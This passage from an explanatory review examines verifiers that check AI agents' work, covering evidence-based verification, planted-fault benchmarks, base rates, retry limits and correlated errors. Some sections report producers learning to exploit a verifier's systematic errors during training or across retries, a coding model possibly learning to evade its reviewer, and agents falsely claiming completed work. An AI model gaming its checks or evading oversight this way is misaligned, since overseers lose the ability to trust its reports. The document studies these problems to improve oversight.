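Gandalf, using Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.864 on 2,464 requirements from 24 investment-banking tasks that bankers had judged by hand. Archipelago, a rival that converts changed files to text, scored 0.852 at nearly five times the cost. On a set of personal-assistant tasks, Gandalf scored 0.955 and Archipelago 0.842. AutoRubric, which read only the trace, scored 0.934 on those tasks at less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost. It probably came close to Gandalf because a trace shows clearly whether an agent sent a message or made a booking.

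These comparisons don't show which part of Gandalf's design helps. Removing its written advice about banking or its access to the producer's special data tools made no measurable difference. The producer had often already copied the relevant data into its files.

### Sauron and the house fund

Gandalf normally doesn't see the trace, so it may be unable to check requirements about what the producer did along the way. A verifier that sees only the trace can also miss problems. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails a slide deck to the group the user named. The trace looks routine, and only the final state shows that the group includes someone outside the company.

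Sauron, a verifier that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe, searches both. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a house-fund report. The agent replies, "Done—report updated." Its trace has 51 events, and the task has 30 requirements, including these three:

- The stored house-fund goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data the agent retrieved.
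- The agent consulted the Chase account before it reported the total.

**Planning.** A small model groups requirements that probably need the same evidence, with at most 12 in a group. It also writes a short guide to the run, which suggests where to look but doesn't count as evidence.

**Investigation.** Each group gets its own *investigator*, an agent that starts without the full trace or final state and has to query them. A broad query searches for relevant places, and a narrow one retrieves a value or a few events. Each response is limited to 24,000 characters, and an investigator with three requirements gets about 42 turns and 25 minutes. In this example, the investigator finds the stored goal, $20,000. It then finds that the Amazon total is $1,147 in the report but $1,832.48 in the trace's account data. Finally, it finds the Chase lookup and the event that reported the total, and compares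 their positions.

**Evidence items.** The investigator can't simply assert these findings. It has to submit each one as an item with three parts, a claim x, an evidence type t and a location ℓ:

a = (x, t, ℓ).

There are 12 types, and each requires a certain kind of location. A claim about order, for example, must point to exactly two events.

| Claim | Type | Location | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
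| The stored goal is $20,000 | Value in the final state | budget.house_fund.goal | A program compares the values |
| The saved Amazon total differs from the retrieved one | Discrepancy between trace and state | The report and the account lookup | A separate model call reads both |
| The Chase lookup came before the report of the total | Order of events | The two events | A program compares their positions |

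**Checking the items.** A separate part of Sauron, the *evidence verifier*, fetches the material at each location. A program checks simple facts, such as a stored value or the order of events. An isolated model call handles claims that need interpretation, such as the claim that the report attributes overspending to one-off Amazon purchases. It checks whether the cited material fully supports the claim. It receives only the claim and that material, so the investigator's theories can't influence it.

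If the check fails, the investigator gets the reason and can try again. Sauron would reject a claim that a lookup returned $200 if the record shows $250. It rejects the claim that the agent emailed the report, because the cited source doesn't exist. A program goes through every recorded call to establish that the agent never used a tool.

**The verdict.** The investigator proposes "met" or "unmet" for each requirement and cites its items. A *finalizer* discards items that failed their check, then accepts the verdict only if at least one item remains and the remaining items support it. Here, the goal and Chase requirements are met, and the Amazon requirement is unmet. Each verdict comes with a receipt.

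If the investigator runs out of turns or time, Sauron marks the remaining requirements "unmet" and adds a note that evidence is missing. An orchestrator should treat a verdict with that note as "not verified".

### Agreement with human labels

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements. Two people judged every requirement, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. All verifiers examined the same recorded runs, and those being compared used the same language model.

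With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96, with 65 wrong verdicts, and Gandalf scored 0.92, with 121. Sauron's lead was wider on the 411 requirements about the producer's actions (0.97 against 0.90) than on those about results (0.96 against 0.93). The 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge system scored 0.52 because it wrongly rejected over a thousand requirements. Sauron also scored highest with the other seven models. It cost about $3 per task, 23% less than Gandalf.

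The cost difference may be partly due to batch size, since Gandalf checked about 16 requirements per session. In Dücker and colleagues' own tests, raising this to 64 cut the cost by more than half and lowered F1 only from 0.880 to 0.858. Larger batches might therefore have made Gandalf cheaper here too, with a small loss of accuracy.

Sanayei and colleagues also examined all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the human labels. In 48, Sauron had read the requirement more strictly than the annotators did. For example, when a requirement asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, the annotators accepted a report that said "May 22", but Sauron didn't. Sauron was occasionally too lenient. When a report had to state debt payments of $2,040, Sauron accepted two separate payments that added up to that amount.

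Of the 65 disagreements, 62 were about how to read a requirement. In two of the other three, Sauron ran out of budget, and in the third it accepted weak evidence. Better evidence gathering would therefore fix few of the remaining errors. Clearer requirements would probably help more, especially since the two annotators had disagreed with each other on 5% of the labels.

### Planted faults and the full trace

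The next test used 637 pairs of recorded runs, each made up of one run with a planted fault and one clean control. The 13 kinds of fault included a missing action, an unrequested email, a false claim about completed work and a stored value that differed from the reported one.

| Verifier | What it could inspect | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 97% | 2% |
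| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the full trace | Final state and trace | 74% | 7% |
| AutoRubric | Final message | 51% | 68% |
| AutoRubric with the full trace | Final message and trace | 84% | 13% |

Verifiers without the trace did poorly, as expected, because many of the faults were visible only there. The important comparison is between Sauron and Gandalf with the full trace, since both used GPT-5.6 Sol and could inspect the trace and the final state. Gandalf still missed about a quarter of the faults.

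Gandalf did worst on faults that require comparing the trace with the state. In one kind, a tool reported saving a value, but the final state didn't contain it. On these faults, the share caught minus the false alarm rate was −0.10 for Gandalf and a perfect 1.00 for Sauron. Gandalf had the evidence it needed but didn't reliably use it.

AutoRubric's failures on these faults are weaker support for that conclusion, because it had no access to the final state. Its score of −0.94 on altered stored values is also odd. If only the state had differed between the two runs, AutoRubric should have given both the same verdict and scored about zero. The runs must have differed in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain.

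Gandalf may also have needed better instructions. Sauron instructs its investigator to compare the trace with the state, and one of its evidence types is for this comparison. Gandalf kept its standard instructions, although it doesn't normally receive a trace. The question a verifier gets can matter as much as the evidence. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents had given 46 false answers because of misleading wording in a tool's output. Other models rejected all of them only when given both the missing facts and a direct question about correctness. The question alone didn't help, and the facts alone helped only partly.

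Giving a verifier more time with the evidence may not solve the problem either. The two Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment were more likely to give in to the false note when they had investigated for longer. This is only a correlation, though, and harder cases may take longer to investigate.

### What each part of Sauron contributes

Sanayei and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Sauron, using 860 verdicts. The complete system scored 0.96.

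| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in the investigator's input, instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No isolated reading of claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No check of claims at all | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Isolated reading in place of mechanical comparison | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| One session per requirement | −0.01 | 1.63 |
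| No guide to the run | 0.00 | 1.15 |

Access to the trace matters most, though the figure overstates its value for ordinary tasks because 354 of the 860 verdicts came from the planted-fault test. Giving the verifier the whole trace didn't reduce accuracy, so limited queries mainly save money. This also suggests that trace length wasn't what limited Gandalf's performance.

Checking the evidence items, Sauron's most distinctive feature, adds 0.03 to F1 and accounts for 40% of the cost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be. The gain comes entirely from the isolated reading. Mechanical comparison added nothing measurable, because the model handled simple facts just as well. Nobody tested Sauron without the finalizer, so the finalizer's contribution is unknown.

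### Finding errors in real traces

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces from other agents, contains 841 errors that people marked and sorted into 21 categories. It has no final states, so Sauron had to work from the traces alone. On the 117 traces of agents answering research questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| Measure | Sauron | Gandalf | TRAIL's own judge |
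|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the categories of error present | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Share of error locations found | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Share found with the right category | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Sauron still leads, but these scores are far below 0.96. On the other 31 traces, which came from software tasks, it found and correctly categorized only 10% of the errors. The two location measures don't penalize false alarms, so they favour a verifier that cites many places. Sauron also cost about twice as much as its rivals, since ruling out an error can mean reading the whole trace. But when it ran on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, it beat both rivals running on Sol, at about half their cost.

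### Checking in a different form

Meiklejohn argues that an agent checks work best by examining it in a different form, which he calls a "modality shift". For example, running code produces a result to check, while rereading it only compares text with text. His main example is Cursor, a coding tool whose agent changes a web page, takes a screenshot and checks whether the page matches the request. He ranks this kind of self-check equal to a separate verifier that only rereads the work, and ranks both below a separate verifier that also examines the work in a different form.

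Meiklejohn offers no measurements for this ranking, but *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. It compared how well the same models judged agents' work with and without tools for inspecting the result, on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office programs. On a scale of 0 to 100, tools raised F1 from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than any of the models without them, including Gemini 3 Pro.

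Meiklejohn goes too far in claiming that a different form prevents the same mistake twice. Running the export function exposes a crash, but a producer that wrongly believes an empty export should contain zero bytes will still approve a zero-byte file.

A verifier probably benefits more from new information than from information in a new form. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge that read only the transcript accepted 40% of the changes that had made the work worse. On another task, where the transcript showed whether the work met the specification, the same judge made no such errors, although it was still comparing text with text. The agent accepted all its own claims without checking them against the specification, so its verdicts on its own work were unreliable even on this task.

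A check that runs the work can also reveal very little. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a program had to locate damage in a plate. One automatically written check tested only whether the program had the right interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate as the location. The Veritas check placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder.

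## Errors, repeated attempts and costs in the loop

A verdict has no effect until the orchestrator accepts the work or returns it to the producer with reasons. Vercel's verifier requests changes when it finds specific faults that the producer can fix, and rejects the work outright when the approved plan is wrong, since revising the code can't repair a bad plan.

Vercel allows two revisions, three attempts in all, and then hands the work to a person. The limit saves money and also matters for accuracy, because each new attempt gives wrong work another chance to pass.

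Sometimes a verifier rejects a producer's correct work. For example, it might expect an empty table to be exported as a zero-byte file and reject a correct file that has a header row. The two agents agree about what the function does but disagree about the requirement, so running the export again wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Another agent or a person has to reread the task, because the producer would be approving its own work and the same verifier may repeat its misreading.

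People tend to blame the producer first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tests for coding agents that revive old software. The researchers found 28 defects in the tests, 27 of which they had first blamed on the model. Twenty-four of the defects made correct work fail, and two let wrong work pass. One useful warning sign was that several separately written programs agreed with one another but not with the expected answer. The programs might share a mistake, so this pattern is only a reason to investigate.

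### When nobody could check

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, 50 of them false, and the verifier's sandbox breaks down on a random 100. If the orchestrator treats "not verified" as a pass, about five false claims get through unchecked. If it treats "not verified" as a failure, about 95 correct pieces of work go back to the producer, which may damage working code while looking for a fault that isn't there.

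Counting uncheckable claims as passes can do more harm than the example suggests, because they may be false more often than the rest. It also rewards a producer for leaving out evidence.

A checking program can hide the difference between "wrong" and "not verified". Yin and colleagues point out that some programs catch their own internal errors and then return "fail". The orchestrator receives an ordinary rejection, even though the program may never have completed its check.

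If nothing shows that a check ran on the right work, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rerunning the check without changing the work. The system should record every rerun, because repeating an unreliable check until it passes lets work through by luck. If rerunning can't help, for example because the sandbox lacks a library, the orchestrator can ask for other evidence, accept a narrower claim or hand the question to a person.

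### How many flags are right

Even a good verifier can produce mostly false alarms if few claims are false. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 claims are false. The verifier catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, so it flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones. Only 32% of its 140 flags are right, and the rest waste someone's time. Among the 860 claims it accepts, five are false, so checking has cut the share of false claims from 5% to 0.6%.

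The share of false claims that a verifier flags is its *recall*, and the share of its flags that are right is its *precision*. If p is the share of claims that are false, r the recall and a the false alarm rate, then

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·a).

The same verifier looks very different when p changes:

| False claims among 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | False claims among those accepted |
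|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 8% | 1 of 892 |
| 50 | 140 | 32% | 5 of 860 |
| 400 | 420 | 86% | 40 of 580 |

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured both kinds of error for verifiers that look for fabricated or wrong references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones, so it resembles the verifier in the example. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% but wrongly flagged 5%. If 2% of references were bad, 11% of Claude's flags and 16% of Gemini's would be right. A conference that must have a person check every flag might reasonably prefer Gemini, even though it misses about half of the bad references.

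Letting the model search publication databases didn't solve this problem. With searches, GPT-5.1's recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. If 2% of references were bad, only about 4% of its flags would be right, with or without the searches. Running an ordinary lookup program first, and asking a language model only about the uncertain references, gave a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 4%. However, Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

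False alarms also do damage when the producer responds to them. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses what happens if a new attempt replaces every flagged result. Let R be the share of wrong results that the producer repairs and D the share of right results that it spoils. For the 140 flags above, the number of correct results changes by

45·R − 95·D.

If the producer repairs 60% of the wrong results, it gains 27 correct results, but it loses that whole gain if it also spoils more than 28% of the right ones. In the paper's test, replacing every flagged answer gained eight correct answers. The best policy compared the old and new answers before choosing. It gained 15 and raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. An orchestrator can limit how many right results are spoiled by letting the producer defend its work with evidence instead of always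 demanding a change.

### Trying until something passes

Suppose a wrong attempt passes with probability b. The verifier rejects one wrong attempt with probability 1 − b, and k of them in a row with probability (1 − b)ᵏ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − b)ᵏ.

With b = 0.05 and ten wrong attempts, this is about 40%. Many verifiers have been worse than that. According to *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, a summary of research at Microsoft, two earlier verifiers for computer-using agents had false acceptance rates above 22% and 45%, and Microsoft's new one has a rate near zero. The table shows how quickly such rates add up:

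| Chance that one wrong attempt passes | After 3 wrong attempts | After 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 45% | 83% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that b is constant and that verdicts are independent, and neither is quite true. At one extreme, the verifier always accepts one kind of error and always rejects the rest. If 5% of tasks lead the producer to make the kind it accepts every time, the chance of a false acceptance stays at 5% however often the producer tries. Any mixture of errors that are easy and hard to catch, with the same average b, gives a lower chance of a false acceptance than the formula does.

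The chance b that a wrong attempt passes can also rise with each round, because the producer can learn what the verifier looks for from the reasons it gives for rejections. If b starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten wrong attempts passes is 78%. The verifier can reduce this risk by choosing new test inputs in each round and withholding some of them from the producer, though the producer still needs enough detail to find the fault.

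*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated verdicts on the same attempt aren't independent either, so taking a majority vote doesn't easily solve the problem. If a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over a hundred verdicts will nearly always accept it.

In practice, some attempts are right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out what happens when a producer keeps trying until the verifier accepts. If c is the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and w the chance that it is wrong and accepted, then the accepted result is wrong with probability

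w / (c + w).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, and attempts are independent. The next table compares an easier task, where 30% of attempts are right, with a very hard one, where 1% are. The three-attempt limit comes from Vercel.

| Attempts that are right | Limit | Ends with correct work accepted | Ends with wrong work accepted | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
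| 30% | None | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 30% | Three attempts | 58.8% | 7.6% | 33.6% |
| 1% | None | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0% |
| 1% | Three attempts | 2.5% | 14.0% | 83.5% |

On the hard task, an unlimited loop ends with the verifier accepting wrong work 85% of the time, even though it rejects 95% of wrong attempts. A limit on attempts helps most on tasks the producer can hardly ever do, like this one. It has a bigger drawback on the easier task, because a third of the work goes to a person, and the producer would soon have got much of that right. In a chain of five steps, each with an 11.5% chance of a wrong result, there is a 46% chance that at least one is wrong.

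A loop that stops at the first accepted answer can't correct that answer if it is wrong. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models attempted 72 tasks and could try again if their answers failed a set of public checks. Of the answers that passed these checks, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final tests. None of the rejected answers would have passed the final tests. Better repairs could have helped only with rejected answers, so catching the accepted errors would have required better checks.

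### Training a producer against its verifier

Repeated attempts exploit a verifier's errors by chance, but training does so more systematically because it changes the producer to win more acceptances, whether or not the accepted work is right. Research so far suggests that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites work that distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Systematic false acceptances can make training stall or collapse. This is plausibly because random errors mostly add noise, while a verifier that always accepts one kind of wrong answer gives the producer a consistent pattern to learn.

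The same verifier can therefore be good enough for one job and unsafe for another. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, observes that a verifier's errors average out when it only ranks work produced without access to its scores. They don't average out when a producer searches for high scores, because the search tends to find the errors.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate verifiers for training and for reviewing finished code. At OpenAI, the training verifier tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and may raise many false alarms. The reviewer favours precision, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. If one verifier did both jobs, the producer could learn to pass its checks by writing overly cautious or stylised code that makes later review harder.

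OpenAI also watches for signs that its coding model has learned to evade the reviewer, which is built on the same model. Authors revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on the model's changes and 53% of its comments on people's changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight isn't weakening much. But the measure counts only comments the reviewer made, so it can't reveal faults it no longer notices.

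### Planted errors and the CRED benchmark

Measuring recall requires knowing which errors a verifier missed, so researchers often plant errors and count how many the verifier finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) did this for economics in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, too many for experts to check. They wrote a catalogue of possible mistakes, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and built a benchmark that measures how often a verifier detects them.

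By September 2026, 80 configurations had been tested on papers with a single error. The first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier, had found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a configuration called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. These prices are for weak verifiers, though, which miss at least half of the errors.

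The 99% has no matching figure for precision, because the expert who assessed precision judged the findings of an earlier configuration, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott selected it. The missing figure matters because a verifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on financial statements, seven of 14 runs found every planted error but also flagged every clean statement. Claude Sonnet 4 found every observable error and flagged no clean statement, so finding those errors didn't require false alarms.

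Recall on CRED fell when a paper contained more than one error, as real papers often do. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review. The benchmark covers only the mistakes in its catalogue.

Planted errors, like those in Sauron's fault tests, may be easier to find than natural ones. In *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of this kind, language models inserted the errors into published papers, and these may be errors that language models readily notice. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* used 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. The best model found 21.1% of them, with a precision of 6.1%, but the models tested are now old.

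Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) reports a newer test by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several AI models to check four published theory papers that each contained a known error. None of the models found the true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are a small sample, and theory differs from the empirical work in CRED, but the result is a good reason not to expect 99% on natural errors.

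The same uncertainty affects a claim about the 1,000 AI-written papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of them and some error in all of them. A separate review of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. A person also looked over the serious errors in that review, which probably removed some false alarms.

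Small false alarm rates add up when a verifier checks each paper for many kinds of error. If it checks for 50 kinds of severe error, with a 2% false alarm rate for each, it will flag 64% of flawless papers. The AI-written papers are probably much worse than the journal papers, but nobody can say how much worse without knowing how many of the flags were right.

### Checking each step of the work

Checking only the finished work lets an early mistake affect everything after it. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking intermediate steps helps in six multi-agent systems. At each step the system produced three possible continuations, and a verifier chose the best. In some runs the verifier chose after each agent's output, and in others after a full round by all the agents. The tasks were problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and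 GAIA questions that require searching for information.

They compared three kinds of verifier: a language-model judge, a *reward model* trained to score finished answers, and a *process reward model* trained to score single steps. Each kind had 36 combinations of system, task set and checking level:

| Verifier | Combinations with higher average accuracy than without checking |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 29 of 36 |
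| Reward model | 22 of 36 |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 |

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking steps doesn't consistently improve results. That is fair for the two reward models, but perhaps too pessimistic about the judge. Still, the gains are uncertain. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth three or four percentage points, and results varied a lot between runs. Systems with a verifier also produced three continuations at every step, and a vote among three complete runs might have done as well.

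Neither checking each agent nor checking each round was best everywhere. One system, in which agents debate an answer, scored 81% on the 2024 problems when the judge checked each agent, 73% when it checked each round and 74% without checking. Giving the judge the whole history didn't reliably help. It did about as well when it saw only the current step, which in one system used a third as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes).

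The judge mainly made the systems more consistent. With it, they solved in every run problems that they had previously solved only in some, but they rarely solved one that had failed every time. A verifier can only choose among the continuations it gets, so if all three are wrong, it will pick a wrong one. The study used GPT-5-mini both to do the work and to judge it, so stronger models may give different results. Its verifiers also scored text without running anything. The case for checking steps is stronger when a step produces something a program can test, such as a repaired function.

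### Who checks the verifier

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott connect their benchmark to a problem that the economist David Rahman studied in 2012: if a monitor checks the workers, someone must check the monitor. Adding a second verifier doesn't solve this, because the second one needs checking too. People can end the chain by testing a verifier on cases where they already know the right verdict. For example, it should reject the old export function and accept a repaired one that they have tested thoroughly.

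In *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, Pan suggests testing a verifier on three kinds of work: work that should pass, work with an obvious fault, and work whose fault only a real check would reveal. For the export function, the last kind might be a version that handles an empty file but crashes on one with only a header row. Pan gives no measurements, but the suggestion is sensible because a verifier that merely repeats "tests pass" can do well on the first two kinds.

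A verifier that catches all of 20 planted faults could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. Such a test also covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI agents that check economic theory, similarly says that a verifier has not certified a claim just because it failed to break it.

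People also have to agree on what counts as an error, which more testing can't settle. In Kim and colleagues' ranking, which verifier came first depended on whether a real paper cited with inaccurate details counted as a hallucinated reference. Once people agree on a definition, *E-valuator* offers a method for turning a verifier's scores into accept-or-reject decisions with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

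### When more checking stops paying

Trębacz and colleagues give a simple rule for deciding whether a flag is worth raising. Let P be the chance that the flag is right, S the cost it saves if so, V the cost of looking into it and F the damage from a false alarm. The flag is worth raising if

P·S − V − (1 − P)·F > 0, or equivalently P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose catching a real fault saves an hour, looking into a flag takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. Checking flags then saves time overall if more than 15/70, or 21%, of them are right. The verifier with 32% precision is above that threshold. If only 1% of claims were false, its precision would be 8%, which is below it.

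A second check is usually less useful than the first because fewer errors remain. In the base-rate example, the 860 accepted claims included five false ones. A second verifier that was equally accurate and made independent errors would, on average, catch 4.5 of these and wrongly reject 85.5 true claims, so only 5% of its rejections would be correct. That share would be even lower if it tended to miss the same errors as the first.

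A similar pattern appears in Wizwand's *Error Discovery on 30 artifacts*, a table of benchmark results that compares one round of review with two. The second round raised the average number of real errors found per item from 2.6 to 3.1, while false alarms rose from 5.2 to 9.7.

Another way to use a second verifier is to accept a claim only if both verifiers approve it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tried this on numbers in papers written by AI agents, checking whether each number came from the recorded results. Claude Opus 5.5 alone approved 102 claims, of which 91 were right. When a simple matching program also had to approve them, 52 passed and 51 were right. The second check removed ten wrong claims but also 40 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim is at least four times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

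Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults even with a small budget for each check, and that a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. They could test this only on faults that people had already confirmed. Verification can take far longer than the work being checked, as it did in Agent-as-a-Verifier.

As model prices fall, checks get cheaper but the time people spend investigating flags does not, so false alarms make up a larger share of the total cost. The right amount of checking then depends mainly on the harm a missed error would do. If the producer is about to delete the only copy of a customer's data, and a mistake would mean a hundred hours of work, the same formula justifies raising a flag that has a 0.25% chance of being right.

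## When the verifier shares the producer's blind spots

A verifier's mistakes are often related to the producer's, and assuming that they are independent makes adding a verifier look more effective than it is. Suppose the producer overlooks empty files when it repairs an export function, and the verifier overlooks them when it chooses its tests. The verifier then accepts the claim that the function is fixed, even though both agents may be good at nearly everything else.

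### How shared difficulty hides errors

For a task x that the orchestrator might assign, let p(x) be the chance that the producer makes an error and m(x) the chance that the verifier misses that error. The chance of an undetected error on x is then p(x)·m(x), and the overall rate of undetected errors is the average of this over all such tasks, E[p·m].

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same cases. Its definition is

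Cov(p, m) = E[(p − E[p])·(m − E[m])],

and multiplying out the brackets turns the right side into E[p·m] − E[p]·E[m]. Therefore

undetected error rate = E[p]·E[m] + Cov(p, m).

If the producer's errors and the verifier's misses were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and one could simply multiply the two averages. Here is an example in which they are related:

| Cases | Share of all cases | p | m | p·m |
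|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

Multiplying the averages predicts that 1.3% of cases end in an undetected error. The true rate is 5.0%, and about 96% of those errors come from the hard cases.

The example also shows how a test can overstate a verifier's accuracy. If someone plants one error in each of many randomly chosen cases, the verifier misses 12.5% of the planted errors. But it misses 48% of the producer's own errors, because most of those are in hard cases. This is a reason to distrust high scores on planted errors, such as those in the CRED benchmark, and to test a verifier on past mistakes by the producer it will check.

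More verifiers of the same kind don't help much. The next table assumes that each one has the same m(x), and that their verdicts on any single case are independent:

| Check on the producer's work | Undetected errors | Prediction from multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| One verifier | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Two verifiers, either of which can reject | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Three verifiers, by majority vote | 5.4% | 0.5% |
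| One verifier, plus a check that misses 30% of errors in every case | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The majority vote does worse than a single verifier because each verifier misses 80% of the errors in hard cases, so the majority is usually wrong on them. Adding the check in the last row helps far more than adding a second copy of the verifier because the check is just as good on hard cases as on easy ones, even though it misses more errors on average than the verifier, which misses 12.5%.

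The formula adapts a result from research on software diversity, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the programs decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) be the proportion of possible programs that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random then fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

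The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programmers who never speak to each other will still tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

A verifier does a different job from the producer, so it has its own function m, and the variance is replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* showed that such forced diversity can in theory do better than independence. In the example, a verifier that missed 13% of errors in easy cases and 8% in hard ones would have the same average as before, but would let through only 1.1%.

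### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The classic test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th version that had already passed several million tests.

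Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Several tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for only one of the two angles that show this. A producer that fails to handle the empty file makes much the same kind of mistake. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

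The experiment covered one problem, and its longest program had 1,004 lines. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. They had originally concluded only that extra versions may still help, but less than they would if the versions failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

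Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with them again. Programmers are only a loose analogy for language models, but the 1990 result suggests that a new session or a slightly reworded instruction may not be enough to remove a shared blind spot.

### How often language models share errors

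*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, answered by 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on the smaller set and seven on the larger, so most of the agreement also exists between companies. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to share an error, and such questions make up more of a good model's apparent mistakes.

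Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what similarity does to a judge. They measured it as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right agree 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 88% of the time, κ is 0.36.

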